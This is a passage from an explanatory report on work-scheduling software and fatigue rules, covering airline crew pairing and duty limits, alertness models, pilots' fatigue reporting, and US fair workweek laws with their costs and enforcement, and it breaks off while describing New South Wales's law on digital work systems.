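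Even perfect enforcement would come after the fact, because the TLC adds up trips that have already taken place. A company whose dispatch system ignores the city-wide limit therefore risks a fine at most, and the driver's second app risks no fine. To make the limit a hard constraint, each app would have to check the driver's combined total before offering a trip. A city-run register could return only yes or no, so that Uber wouldn't learn how much someone drives for Lyft.

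A limit on couriers' riding time in hot weather would need such a register too. If two platforms each allowed 60 minutes of riding in any two hours, a courier who used both could ride for the full 120 minutes without breaking either limit.

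## Fatigue limits in airline crew scheduling

Pilots, like truck drivers, have legal limits on their hours and a minimum rest between shifts. But airlines plan most of a pilot's work weeks ahead, so they have time to compare many legal schedules and pick a less tiring one. Some do this by predicting how alert the crew will be on each flight. Their scheduling software treats the legal limits as hard constraints and can use the predictions to penalize the most tiring of the legal schedules.

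### Building a crew schedule

Crews are an airline's second-largest expense after fuel, according to Korte and Yorke-Smith's *An aircraft and schedule integrated approach to crew scheduling*, so small savings matter. The basic unit of planning is the pairing, a sequence of flights for one crew that starts and ends at the crew's home airport. *Aircraft routing and crew pairing* (2017), which describes how Air France plans pairings, allows a pairing to last up to four days and counts its cost as wages plus hotel nights. The software must choose pairings that cover each flight exactly once at the lowest total cost. In a later step, called rostering, the airline assigns the pairings to individual pilots.

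The calculation includes only legal pairings. *Airline Crew Pairing Optimization Framework for Large Networks with Multiple Crew Bases* (2020) groups the conditions for a legal pairing into duty rules, the requirement to return to base, and the airline's own rules, such as not putting a crew up overnight in its home city.

Suppose an airline has to cover six return trips from Paris in a day, and a crew costs 600 euros for the day plus 100 euros per trip. The software starts with three crews flying two trips each, for 2,400 euros, or 400 euros a trip. It then looks for a legal pairing that costs less than the current value of its trips. A three-trip pairing costs 900 euros and covers trips valued at 1,200, so the software adds it to the list and solves the problem again. Two crews can now fly all six trips for 1,800 euros. Real timetables allow far too many legal pairings to list in advance,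 so solvers generate them a few at a time, a method known as column generation. The value the method gives each trip is the shadow price of covering it.

The search favours long days because they spread each crew's fixed cost over more flights. Korte and Yorke-Smith's model plans aircraft and crews together and can also shift departure times. In a real case it needed 10% fewer duties, so the average duty contained about 11% more flying. As the software improves, pilots' schedules move closer to the legal limits, so it matters more where those limits are set.

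### The legal limits

American passenger airlines have followed federal rules called Part 117 since 2014. The main limit applies to the flight duty period, which runs from when a pilot reports for work until the aircraft parks after the last flight. The limit depends on when the pilot starts and on the number of flights. These are some of the maximums for a crew without extra pilots to take turns resting, from *Table B to Part 117* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules.

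| Start of duty | 1 flight | 4 flights | 7 or more flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–03:59 | 9 hours | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| 05:00–05:59 | 12 hours | 12 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 07:00–11:59 | 14 hours | 13 hours | 11.5 hours |
| 17:00–21:59 | 12 hours | 11 hours | 9 hours |
| 23:00–23:59 | 10 hours | 9 hours | 9 hours |

The table of pilots' duty limits accounts for the body clock. A duty that starts at midnight may last only nine hours, whereas a truck driver's 14-hour window is the same at any time of day.

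Pilots must also have 10 hours of rest before a duty, including a chance for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep, and 30 consecutive hours off in every seven days. Under *14 CFR 117.25*, the rest rule as published by the American pilots' union ALPA, a pilot who finds that the rest won't allow eight hours of sleep must tell the airline and can't report for duty until the rest is long enough. eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* caps duty at 60 hours in a week and 190 in four weeks, and flying at 100 hours in four weeks and 1,000 in a year.

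Those caps count a pilot's flying for every airline, whereas Uber's limit does not count driving for other companies. An airline may not schedule, and a pilot may not accept, a duty that exceeds the caps.

Cargo pilots don't have this protection because the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Title 14 Part 117* covers passenger operations only. The agency reasoned that extending the rules to cargo would cost airlines far more than it would save by preventing crashes, since a cargo plane carries only a few people. That calculation is based on the lives on board, but a cargo pilot who flies at night is no less tired than a passenger pilot. Cargo airlines can follow Part 117 voluntarily, according to FAA's *FAR Part 117*. The others use older, looser rules.

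The European Union's limits have a similar structure. A duty of one or two flights may last up to 13 hours if it starts between 06:00 and 13:29, and up to 11 hours if it starts in the evening or at night. Each flight after the second lowers the limit by half an hour. Airlines may extend a pilot's duty by an hour up to twice a week. They must give pilots at least 12 hours' rest at their home base and 10 elsewhere.

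### Predicting alertness

Duty tables can't tell whether a pilot has slept. Alertness models try to estimate this. The Boeing Alertness Model, one of the most widely used, builds on the three-process model by the sleep researchers Torbjörn Åkerstedt and Simon Folkard. It combines a reserve that runs down while a person is awake and refills during sleep, a daily rhythm, and grogginess after waking. Leaving out the grogginess and a smaller 12-hour rhythm, the calculation is roughly:

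reserve = 2.4 + (reserve on waking − 2.4) × e^(−0.0353 × hours awake)

body clock = 2.5 × cos(15° × (time of day − 16.8))

sleepiness = 10.9 − 0.6 × (reserve + body clock)

A person's alertness reserve is about 14 after a good night's sleep. It falls quickly in the first hours awake and then more slowly, and during sleep it recovers quickly at first and then more slowly. The body clock raises alertness most shortly before 17:00 and lowers it most just before 05:00. Together, the reserve and the body clock give a score on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which 1 means extremely alert, 7 means sleepy but able to stay awake without effort, and 9 means fighting sleep.

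One pilot wakes at 07:00, starts work at 09:00 and begins the last descent at 22:00. After 15 hours awake, the pilot scores 5.0. A second pilot starts work at 17:00 and begins the last descent at 04:00, after two flights. The second duty is two hours shorter, and both are legal under Part 117. If the second pilot slept until 13:00, the score is 6.8. If the pilot woke at 08:00 and couldn't sleep again before work, it is 7.5.

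Airlines usually give a fatigue model only the roster, so the model has to predict when a pilot will sleep as well as how alert the pilot will be.

### What a gain in alertness costs

A scheduling system can use the score as a cut-off, discarding any pairing with a flight below a chosen level of alertness, or as a penalty added to the pairing's cost. If the three-trip day in the Paris example is legal but leaves the crew tired by the last landing, a penalty of 250 euros raises its cost to 1,150 euros. That is still below the 1,200 euros that its trips are worth, so the airline uses two crews. A penalty of 350 euros raises the cost to 1,250 euros, and the software keeps three crews on shorter days. The airline then pays 600 euros more to spare two crews a tiring day, or 300 euros per crew. Setting the penalty too low does less harm here than it does with a courier's heat penalty, because the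 legal limits still rule out the worst days.

Jeppesen, which sells scheduling software, promotes scoring fatigue risk on individual flights and across the network in *Fatigue Risk Management Strategies Every Airline Should Implement*. Its example is a 17-hour duty across several time zones, which an airline can't assume is safe just because it is legal. Academic papers on the same idea include *Airline crew pairing with fatigue* (Yildiz, Gzara and Elhedhli, 2017) and *Research on optimization of flight crew scheduling considering pilot fatigue* (2024), which adjusts an alertness model for differences between pilots.

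The most detailed comparison of cost and alertness comes from the companies behind the Boeing model. In *The Best Rest* (2010), Hellerström, Eriksson and colleagues used Jeppesen's optimiser to build schedules for the Airbus A320 timetables of China Southern, Lufthansa and Northwest. They did so under the American, European and Chinese duty rules of the time, and again with only a minimum level of predicted alertness in place of duty rules.

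The American rules, which had no real limit on duty time and allowed rest periods as short as eight hours, gave the most productive schedules of the three rule sets and the least protection against fatigue. Part 117 later replaced them for passenger flights, but cargo airlines can still use rules of that generation. Schedules built with only a minimum alertness level needed fewer resources than those built under any of the three rule sets, and their predicted alertness was higher.

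That result deserves caution, because the same model set the floor and scored the outcome. Any error in the model would make its schedules look better than they are, and Hellerström and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had fully validated it in airline operations. Without duty limits, such an error would also directly affect pilots' working hours. This is a good reason to use a model within the legal limits instead of replacing them.

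Their second experiment is more useful, since it improved a set of ordinary rules. They told the optimiser to look for the most tiring schedules that the Chinese rules allowed, then wrote rules to block the patterns it found. They also checked which rules the alertness-based schedule broke most often, taking this as a sign that those rules were needlessly strict. They tried nine changes and kept five. The new rules stopped pilots from reporting for work twice in a day and shortened duties that ran late into the night. In exchange, the rules allowed more flying within a duty and shorter rests, with a new limit on the duty after a short rest.

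Average flying time per duty day rose from 5 hours 59 minutes to 6 hours 21 minutes, or 6%. Predicted alertness on the most tiring flights improved by 250 to 700 points on a scale of 10,000. If that scale maps evenly onto the nine-point scale, the gain is between a fifth and just over half a point. Alertness improved without reducing flying time because the original rules restricted some harmless schedules and permitted some bad ones. Once an airline has fixed such rules, it needs more crews to improve alertness further, as in the Paris example.

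### Predictions and pilots' own ratings

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) paid for a comparison of the Boeing model's predictions with crews' own sleepiness ratings. Aeschbach, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Performance Metrics and Benchmark*, found that the averages agreed well. In 362 duties with up to nine flights, both the ratings and the predictions rose with each flight. By the ninth, the model predicted 6.5 and crews reported 5.9.

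It was less accurate in some conditions. For duties of three to seven flights, it underestimated how often crews became very sleepy. For duties under nine hours by crews whose body clocks might not have adjusted to local time, it predicted sleepiness about four points too high, although the study included only 21 duties by such crews.

Aeschbach and colleagues also made the test easier than airline practice by giving the model each person's actual sleep record, which generally improves its accuracy. They did not set out to validate the model, and the agreement is between group averages. If a schedule's average score is 7, roughly half of the pilots who fly it will be sleepier than that, so a cut-off for the group average has to be well below the level that the airline wants each pilot to avoid.

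Crews' ratings also show how tiring legal schedules can be. In *Merge of the Results of the Current and Previous Contract*, Sallinen, Åkerstedt and colleagues (2025) combined two studies of flights under the European limits and reported how often crews rated themselves 7 or higher at the start of the last descent.

| Type of duty | Share rating themselves 7 or higher |
|---|---|
| Daytime | 16% |
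| Late finish | 31% |
| Night | 32% |
| Night, more than 10 hours | 42% |
| More than 13 hours, starting between 06:00 and 13:29 | 40% |

Sallinen and colleagues cite driving experiments in which almost half of the participants had a significantly higher risk of an accident or erratic driving within minutes of giving a rating of 7. The figure doesn't apply directly to flying, partly because two pilots can check each other.

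The studies also raise doubts about the 13-hour threshold. Aeschbach and colleagues found that crews on daytime-start duties became sleepier mostly once duties reached 11 hours, and that crews were about as sleepy on duties of 11 to 13 hours as on longer ones. The longest duties averaged only 13.5 hours, so the study doesn't show how crews would cope with 15-hour duties.

### Exceeding a limit with data

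Under Section 117.7, the FAA can approve an airline's request to exceed the standard limits if the airline has a fatigue risk management system that protects against fatigue-related accidents at least as well as the limits do. The airline needs a written policy, training, fatigue reporting by crews, fatigue monitoring, incident reporting and regular evaluation. In Europe, an airline can similarly propose its own scheme, and regulators assess the evidence. EASA's *Fatigue Risk Management* treats the standard limits as the baseline.

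This puts the burden of proof on the airline, which has to collect data on a proposed schedule before it becomes routine. In the Amazon case, by contrast, Washington State had to prove that the pace of work was dangerous.

Alertness models can help airlines choose which schedules to test, but they can't prove that a schedule is safe. Australia's regulator, CASA (2010), describes them as an optional tool with limitations that airlines must take into account. Reaction-time tests are also weak evidence, since Sallinen and colleagues found that the results barely changed with a duty's start time, length or number of flights. The remaining evidence is mostly sleep records and crews' own ratings.

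Whether a new schedule looks safe depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose an airline proposes a night schedule on which 40% of crews rate themselves 7 or higher. It looks safe enough next to legal night duties of more than ten hours, where the rate is 42%, but very poor next to daytime duties, where it is 16%. The airline also needs data from about 360 duties of each kind to tell a rate of 32% from one of 42% by the usual statistical standards.

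An airline can get relief without any such proof, as happened in India. The country's regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), tightened pilots' duty rules in 2025. That December IndiGo, India's largest airline, cancelled thousands of flights because it had too few pilots available under the new rules. The DGCA deferred the second phase of the rules, which had been due that November, according to Hindustan Times' *No easing of pilot duty rules from March* (2026). In September 2026 a pilots' federation complained that temporary exemptions had become prolonged practice, according to The New Indian Express' *Pilots’ body urges DGCA to strictly enforce flight duty hours* (2026).

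IndiGo had too few pilots for a legal schedule, so it cancelled flights, and then the regulator, the DGCA, relaxed part of the limit. The rules do burden airlines, and IndiGo's managing director, Rahul Bhatia, has asked for a review, arguing that they cut pilots' productivity and make Indian airlines less competitive, according to Free Press Journal's *IndiGo MD Rahul Bhatia Calls For Review Of Pilot Duty Rules*. But an airline knows the date of a new rule well in advance and can hire for it. The DGCA now says it won't ease the rules from March 2027.

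### Flying tired without reporting it

Both the penalty and the approval route depend on pilots reporting when a schedule exhausts them, because the airline can't otherwise find out where its model is wrong.

Many pilots don't report fatigue. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, surveyed pilots in 32 countries in August and September 2026 and asked what they usually do when fatigue makes them unfit to fly. According to EconoTimes' *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported* (2026), 37.2% report it as fatigue, 16.8% report sick, and 24.2% fly and say nothing. Only the first group gives the airline information it can use to fix the schedule, because a pilot who calls in sick appears in the records as ill.

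Walsh (2026), in *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, reports that 76.8% of about 7,200 pilots surveyed had at least one microsleep in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. According to EconoTimes, those pilots had ticked at least one item on a list that also included head nodding and difficulty staying alert, so the number who fell asleep is unknown. The pilots also chose to take part, and tired pilots had more reason to do so.

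Earlier surveys also found low trust among pilots. Only 11.9% of pilots in 2026 trusted their airline's fatigue reporting system, compared with 12% in the 2023 edition, described in ETSC's *Survey raises concerns over commercial pilot fatigue in Europe* (2023). In that edition, 11% thought their reports had led to safer operations, which may explain why others don't file them. A 2016 survey is better evidence of how pilots in general feel, because its 7,239 respondents were statistically representative of European pilots, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. LSE's *Half of airline pilots report fatigue which could jeopardise passenger safety* (2016) reports that 51% of them said their airline didn't take fatigue seriously. Most respondents thought their company had a strong safety culture, though those at low-cost and cargo airlines were more negative.

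Money and job security are part of the reason. A June 2026 EASA report found that some crew members weigh lost pay or contract renewal when deciding whether to declare themselves unfit, according to Aviation Today's *EASA report exposes safety reporting divide and rising aircrew fatigue concerns*. EASA found no evidence that such contracts directly make flying less safe, but it had limited records to work with, according to *EASA report highlights fatigue and communication issues* by ETF, the European transport workers' union. Those records also leave out crews who keep quiet about being unfit.

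The same pressure affects the one limit that pilots can loosen themselves. When a delay would push a duty past its legal maximum, European rules let the captain extend it, normally by up to two hours. This discretion is meant for exceptional circumstances, but in the 2026 survey 38.3% of pilots had used it in the previous four weeks, and 15.2% had used it at least twice. European rules require airlines to handle these decisions without punishing anyone, yet 69.1% of pilots were at least slightly worried about what would happen if they refused. The captain's agreement is a weak safeguard when refusing could harm a career. Airlines could reduce this pressure by scheduling duties at least an hour below the maximum on routes that often run late, so that an ordinary delay wouldn't require an extension.

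## Paying for short notice and short rest in shop and restaurant schedules

An American passenger airline must give a pilot ten hours' rest before a duty and can't pay to shorten it. Most American shop and restaurant workers have no such minimum. Since 2015, nine cities and the state of Oregon have adopted "fair workweek" laws. In most of these places, an employer may still change a schedule late, or have someone close at night and open the next morning, if it pays the worker extra. A scheduling system can weigh that penalty against payroll and sales.

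### From sales forecast to short night

Scheduling software for shops forecasts customers or sales for each part of the day and converts the forecast into a number of staff. If a café expects 60 customers between noon and one o'clock, and each employee can serve 15, the software plans for four people. If the forecast later drops to 45, the fourth person's shift appears unnecessary, and the manager can save the wages by cancelling it.

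Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021), in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, describe employers using such forecasts to give workers few regular hours, add shifts at the last minute, send people home early, and keep others on call for shifts that may not happen. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) reports that most vendors' algorithms grew out of methods for scheduling factory machines. A machine can stop at 23:00 and start again at 06:00 because it doesn't need rest. Software that fills the closing and opening shifts separately, each with the cheapest available person, will sometimes give both to the same employee, which retail workers call a "clopening".

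These practices are common. *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (Schneider and Harknett, 2026) reports surveys of American service workers from 2023 to 2025. About 59% regularly got less than two weeks' notice of their schedule. In the previous month, 63% had the time of a shift changed, 42% worked a clopening and 15% had a whole shift cancelled.

Fluctuating demand explains less of the instability in schedules than the design of scheduling software implies. Williams and colleagues found that changes in customer traffic accounted for only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours at Gap clothing stores. Store managers blamed head office for much of the rest, citing wrong information about deliveries, last-minute changes to promotions and visits by executives. Better forecasts of customer traffic would not remove the instability from these causes.

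### What the laws charge

Seattle's law, which took effect in July 2017, covers hourly workers at shops and restaurants with at least 500 employees worldwide. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Secure Scheduling* sets out the charges for short notice and short rest, and Oregon's are nearly the same. Oregon's law covers about 172,000 people, compared with 40,000 in Seattle and 327,000 in New York City (Healthy Work Campaign, 2023). New York City's rules for fast-food restaurants differ from its rules for shops.

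| | Seattle and Oregon | New York City, fast food | New York City, shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of schedule | 14 days | 14 days | 72 hours |
| Late addition or change of time | One hour's pay | $10–$15 | Extra hours only if the worker agrees |
| Late cancellation or cut | Half the lost pay | $20–$75 | Forbidden |
| Short rest after a closing shift | Time and a half for hours worked within 10 hours of closing | $100 if rest is under 11 hours | No rule |

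Workers in Seattle can refuse a "clopening", a closing shift followed by an opening shift with little rest in between. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' fact sheet *Secure Scheduling Ordinance* specifies that the employer owes a higher rate for a clopening even if the worker asked for the shift. In New York, fast-food workers must consent to clopenings in writing.

Seattle's charge grows as the rest gets shorter, because more of the morning shift falls within the ten hours. New York's charge is $100 whether the rest lasts five hours or ten and a half, so a restaurant that has decided to pay it has no further financial reason to let the worker start later.

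New York's rule for shops is closer to a hard constraint. A shop may not cancel a shift with less than 72 hours' notice, even if it offers to pay the worker, although it can still break the rule and risk having to compensate them.

### When it is cheaper to pay

Suppose a sandwich shop closes at 23:00 on Friday and opens at 06:00 on Saturday. Ana, who earns $20 an hour, works the Friday closing shift. Ben, a shift leader who earns $26, has Friday off. The scheduling software must assign one of them to work from 06:00 to 14:00 on Saturday.

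Without a law, scheduling Ana costs the shop $160 and scheduling Ben costs $208. Under Seattle's rule, the shop owes Ana an extra $10 for each of her first three hours because they fall within ten hours of closing, so she costs $190. Under New York's rule, she costs $260. If Ben has already worked 40 hours that week, the shop must pay him time and a half, and he costs $312.

| Rule | Cost of Ana | Cheaper in an ordinary week (Ben costs $208) | Cheaper in a busy week (Ben costs $312) |
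|---|---|---|---|
| No law | $160 | Ana | Ana |
| Seattle | $190 | Ana | Ana |
| New York City, fast food | $260 | Ben | Ana |
| Minimum of 10 hours' rest | Not allowed | Ben | Ben |

Seattle's charge makes no difference here, and New York's stops making a difference in the busy week, when Ana is probably most tired. If she spends 40 minutes travelling each way and an hour eating and washing, the seven hours between her shifts leave 4 hours and 40 minutes in bed. She can refuse the shift, and the software then has to schedule Ben.

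The charge for cancelling a shift changes some decisions. A six-hour shift costs the shop $120 in wages, so without a law the software would cancel it whenever the extra sales were forecast to earn less than that. In Seattle cancelling costs $60, so it saves money only if the shift would earn less than $60. The software would therefore keep a shift forecast to earn $90 but still cancel one forecast to earn $40.

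The charges can also discourage a shop from scheduling the shift in the first place. Suppose the same six hours would earn $200 on a busy Saturday and nothing on a quiet one, and let p be the chance that it is busy. The shop can post the shift two weeks ahead and cancel it if necessary, or leave it off and add it late for an extra hour's pay. The expected gains are:

post early: 80p − 60(1 − p)

add late: 60p

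Posting the shift early is cheaper only if p is above 0.75. Below that, the cheapest schedule omits the shift, and the worker finds out late whether there is work. Adding the shift late depends on someone agreeing to come in, which is a reason to post it earlier.

Seattle's exceptions weaken the charge further. According to *Your right to a secure schedule*, a guide from the workers' group Working Washington, a shop owes nothing extra when someone volunteers to stay longer to meet unexpected demand, provided the manager made the offer to a group rather than one person. A shop can therefore plan six-hour shifts and ask the whole team who would like to stay for eight.

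### Gap's trial of steadier schedules

These sums assume that an unstable schedule costs an employer only what the law charges. Gap tested that assumption in a randomised trial, run with Williams and colleagues from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago. The researchers assigned 19 stores at random to make five changes and left nine as controls. Managers in the 19 stores

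- kept shift start and end times more consistent across the week,
- gave each employee similar days and times from week to week,
- offered a core group a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week,
- let staff swap shifts through an app without asking a manager, and
- in stores where the data suggested it would raise sales, added staff at fixed times.

Median sales rose by 7% relative to the control stores, and sales per hour of labour by 5%. Over 35 weeks, the researchers estimated the extra revenue at $2.9 million, or about $150,000 a store. The extra staffing cost $31,200. The peer-reviewed analysis by Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022) found a smaller effect on sales. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* reports a 5.1% gain in productivity, from 3.3% more sales and 1.8% less labour. That is still a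 large gain in retail, where companies work hard for increases of 1 or 2%.

Williams and colleagues think productivity probably rose because experienced staff were more likely to stay in the stores with steadier schedules. If so, the usual software minimises the wrong number, because it counts the wages saved by cancelling a shift but not the sales lost when a good salesperson quits over an unpredictable rota.

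The trial also improved sales associates' sleep quality by 6 to 8%, according to the Center for WorkLife Law, which Williams directs. But most staff did not get more hours.

The trial is strong evidence that stores can schedule more steadily without losing money, but it offers little evidence about the laws. Gap had already told all its American stores to give two weeks' notice and stop using on-call shifts, so the control stores did both too. The trial therefore can't show the effect of notice, which is the central requirement of every fair workweek law. None of the five changes set a minimum rest between shifts. Because each store adopted the changes as a package, it's also impossible to tell how much of the gain came from steadier hours and how much from extra staff placed where they would sell more.

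Giving two weeks' notice proved practical, as managers published nearly 90% of schedules at least that far ahead in the first three quarters of 2016. Gap nevertheless cut the requirement to ten days when the study ended.

### What changed in Seattle

To study Seattle's law, Harknett and colleagues used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to recruit workers at the large companies it covers. They compared them with workers at the same companies in 24 other metropolitan areas. They surveyed 754 Seattle workers before the law took effect, 747 in its first year and 441 in its second. The comparison groups for those periods had 5,394, 7,734 and 2,619 workers.

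| Outcome | Effect after two years, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| At least two weeks' notice | +11 |
| Late changes without extra pay | −13 |
| On-call shifts | −7, could be chance |
| Clopenings | −6, could be chance |
| Good or very good sleep | +11 |
| Very or pretty happy | +7 |
| At least one material hardship, such as difficulty paying bills | −10 |

The law had no detectable effect on psychological distress.

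The gain in sleep is surprisingly large, equal to the gain in notice. If notice alone explained it, everyone who gained notice would have had to go from poor sleep to good. Fewer late changes probably helped too, but something else that improved in Seattle over those two years may have contributed. The researchers had only one survey from before the law, so they couldn't check whether Seattle was already following a different trend. The effects were also weaker when they compared Seattle workers with those just outside the city. The researchers suggest that the law may have influenced nearby shops, which would make that comparison understate its effect.

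Harknett and colleagues also estimate that removing all six kinds of unpredictability they measured would raise the share of workers who sleep well from 31% to 80%. That extrapolates too far, because the law reduced the average worker's count of these practices by 0.5, from about 2.8, and the estimate extends that effect to a reduction of three.

Evidence on sleep also comes from Emeryville, California, where Ananat, Gassman-Pines and Fitz-Henley followed 96 hourly workers with young children. Those covered by the local law had less difficulty sleeping after it took effect. Schneider, Harknett and Arbeláez (2026) surveyed 87,123 workers to study five of the laws together. The share with two weeks' notice rose by 13 percentage points, and the share who had worked a clopening in the past month fell by 8. Cancellations and on-call shifts did not clearly fall.

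### Fewer hours, or different workers

Employers' groups argue that if managers must pay for cutting shifts, they will schedule fewer when they are unsure of demand. The economist Yelowitz found some support for this in a 2022 working paper, which Schneider and Harknett review. Using a national household survey, he estimated that the scheduling laws in San Francisco, Seattle, Oregon and New York City raised part-time work by 9 percentage points, mostly among people who wanted full-time jobs.

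The effect, if real, would be serious. If nine workers in every 100 dropped from 40 hours a week to 25, the average would fall by about an hour and 20 minutes. Schneider, Harknett and Arbeláez found no significant change in usual hours across the five laws they studied. Yelowitz's data also don't record where people work, so he assumed they work in the city where they live. That puts many commuters in the wrong group, although such errors more often hide an effect than create one.

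Other studies find narrower costs:

- In Oregon, Gruber (2026) found no overall change in employment or hours, but some of her models showed small gains for men and losses for women, especially new hires. Managers may regard men as easier to schedule two weeks ahead, or men may put up with more unlawful late changes.
- In Philadelphia, Kwon and Raman (2023) found 12% less hiring at three large retailers, though total working time did not change. Kwon and Raman have since removed Philadelphia and Chicago from the published version of the paper, so this result deserves little weight.
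- In Chicago, workers' weekly hours fell slightly, and changes or cancellations became slightly more common, according to the Harvard Kennedy School.

New York City's fair workweek law had no measurable effect on the number of fast-food jobs, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Do fair workweek laws affect labor markets?*. The law may have caused little disruption, or restaurants may have ignored it. The city's later investigations make the second explanation plausible.

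Schneider and Harknett find no study that conclusively shows harm to hours or employment. They co-authored three of the nine studies they review, but they also report the drawbacks that other researchers found. The evidence against a large loss of jobs is stronger than the evidence against a shift toward part-time work.

### Violations and settlements

Two years after Seattle's law took effect, over 40% of the workers it covers still got less than two weeks' notice. In Oregon, hourly workers told interviewers they had more notice and more rest between closing and opening, but that managers still changed schedules late without paying for the change. A 2024 survey in Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers’ and managers’ experiences with Fair Workweek laws can inform enforcement* found that about 60% of workers at covered workplaces got extra pay the last time a manager scheduled their shifts close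 together, extended a shift or changed one.

An employer that doesn't always pay the legal penalty pays less than the full amount on average. In the ordinary week at the sandwich shop, New York's $100 penalty makes Ben $52 cheaper than Ana as the opener. If the shop expected to pay the penalty less than 48% of the time, Ana would be cheaper again.

New York City has done the most to raise that probability. In 2022 its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection received dozens of complaints about several Starbucks cafés. Using reports from hundreds of employees and data from the company, the department found the same pattern elsewhere and extended its investigation to every Starbucks in the city. It found more than 500,000 violations at over 300 locations since 2021, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams, DCWP Announce $38 Million Settlement With Starbucks* (2025).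 Most employees never got a regular schedule, and managers routinely cut hours by more than the 15% the law allows. Starbucks settled for $38.9 million, the most any company has paid in a worker protection case in the city. Of that, $35.5 million goes to over 15,000 workers and $3.4 million covers penalties and costs.

Company records make this kind of case possible. A scheduling system can store when a manager posted each schedule and every change since, and the time clock shows when people actually worked. An investigator can compare these records to find late additions and short rests across hundreds of cafés without relying on anyone's memory. Seattle requires employers to keep records for three years for this purpose. Requiring written consent also helps, because a missing form is itself evidence.

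The Starbucks payment is large in total but small per violation. Most employees get $50 for each week they worked between July 2021 and July 2024, half of what the law requires for one clopening. The $35.5 million comes to at most $71 per violation. The city says workers are legally entitled to $200 to $500 per violation, which would be at least $100 million for 500,000 violations. Settling spares both sides a long case, but a company that expects such terms has less reason to pay the charges when they are due.

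Enforcement has continued under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026. In March the city announced that Salz Management, which runs Dunkin' and Taco Bell restaurants, would pay more than $1.5 million to over 760 workers. It also filed a case against QSR Management, a Dunkin' franchisee on Staten Island, on behalf of about 1,000 workers. *Mamdani Administration Secures Nearly $2M in Restitution* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026) reports that the department had already secured $187,000 for 112 workers in an earlier case involving one of the same owner's locations. If the new allegations are true, that payment did not deter the owner.

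In July the pharmacy chain Walgreens agreed to pay more than $1.6 million to over 570 workers at three Brooklyn stores, about $2,800 each, plus $163,000 in penalties. The stores had not given 72 hours' notice and had required extra hours without notice or consent, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mamdani Administration Recovers $2.3 Million for Workers in Major Labor Rights Crackdown* (2026). Seattle's cases have been smaller. In June 2024 the sandwich chain Potbelly settled allegations that included failing to pay the higher rate for short rest, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Office of Labor Standards Announces Seventh Anniversary of Seattle’s Secure Scheduling Ordinance* (2024).

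Enforcement seems to matter more than the wording of the law. Researchers found that the share of workers with two weeks' notice rose by 25 percentage points in New York City and by 5 in Philadelphia, whose law has similar provisions. They attribute the difference to New York's enforcement and high penalties.

Software companies now sell compliance as a feature. In Reserva (2026), *What NYC's Latest Fair Workweek Cases Mean for Employers*, the scheduling software company Workforce.com used the Walgreens settlement to ask employers whether their business was ready. How much such software protects workers depends on how the vendor programs the rule. The software can refuse to publish a schedule with only seven hours of rest between shifts, add $100 to the schedule's cost, or show the manager a warning. A warning leaves the decision to a manager whose bosses judge them on payroll. Adding the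 cost has the same effect as the law, so a shop can still pay for the short rest in a busy week.

### A charge or a minimum rest

One argument for a charge rather than a ban is that some workers want these shifts. Many part-time workers want more hours, including 45% of part-time sales staff at one retailer that Williams and colleagues cite. A student might gladly close on Saturday and open on Sunday to keep the week free for classes. A ban would prevent this, but under a charge the student could do it and earn extra. A charge also works better in emergencies, such as when the only other person with a key is ill.

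But consent means less when the person asking also decides next week's hours. Pilots in Europe worry about refusing to extend a duty even though the rules protect them, and a part-time cashier has much less protection. Extra pay high enough to deter the employer can also tempt a tired worker who needs the money, as heat bonuses can for couriers.

The results so far suggest that charges reduce short rests but don't come close to ending them. In Seattle, 37% of workers had done a clopening in the month before the first survey, and a fall of 6 percentage points would leave almost a third still doing them. The charge in Los Angeles is similar, and a small study there found a drop of 32 percentage points, but with a wide margin of error. None of the nine evaluations measured accidents or injuries, so the harm caused by the remaining short rests is unknown.

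European Union law entitles workers to 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24. Collective agreements can depart from this, but workers must normally get equivalent rest later, so employers can't simply pay for the missing hours.

A law could both forbid rest of less than eight hours between shifts and require extra pay for rest of eight to 11 hours. Ana could then start at 07:00 on Saturday with extra pay, but not at 06:00, so the shop would need Ben for the first hour. The student could still close and open on the same weekend if the shop opened late enough. The minimum should be based on the time people need for sleep, travel and meals, since extra pay can address preferences for longer rest.

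Even a strict minimum rest period would apply only within one company's schedule, so someone who closes one shop at 23:00 could still open another company's shop at 06:00 without either employer breaking a rule. At the retailer where so many part-timers wanted more hours, 31% of them had more than one job.

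## Laws that hold companies responsible for unsafe automated assignment

Fair workweek laws let employers use certain schedules if they pay extra. Two newer laws regulate the assigning software itself. The Australian state of New South Wales passed one in February 2026. The European Union adopted the other, which covers app-based work, in 2024 and gave its member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Neither law sets a numerical limit on temperature, hours or deliveries. Companies must work out which assignments are unsafe, and a court may later disagree with them.

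### What New South Wales requires

The Australian law amends New South Wales's general safety statute, the Work Health and Safety Act 2011. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". That covers a dispatch engine like Meituan's, and also a café's rota program that gives each spare shift to the cheapest available person, because that rule is an algorithm. The original bill also listed "software", but Parliament deleted the word to meet concerns that the law would cover email and messaging, according to the law firm Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*.

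The amendment adds digital work systems to the general duty that every business already owes its workers. It also creates section 21A, which deals with assignment. A business must ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that the allocation of work by a digital work system does not put a worker's health and safety at risk. It must also consider whether the allocation creates any of four risks:

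- excessive or unreasonable workloads,
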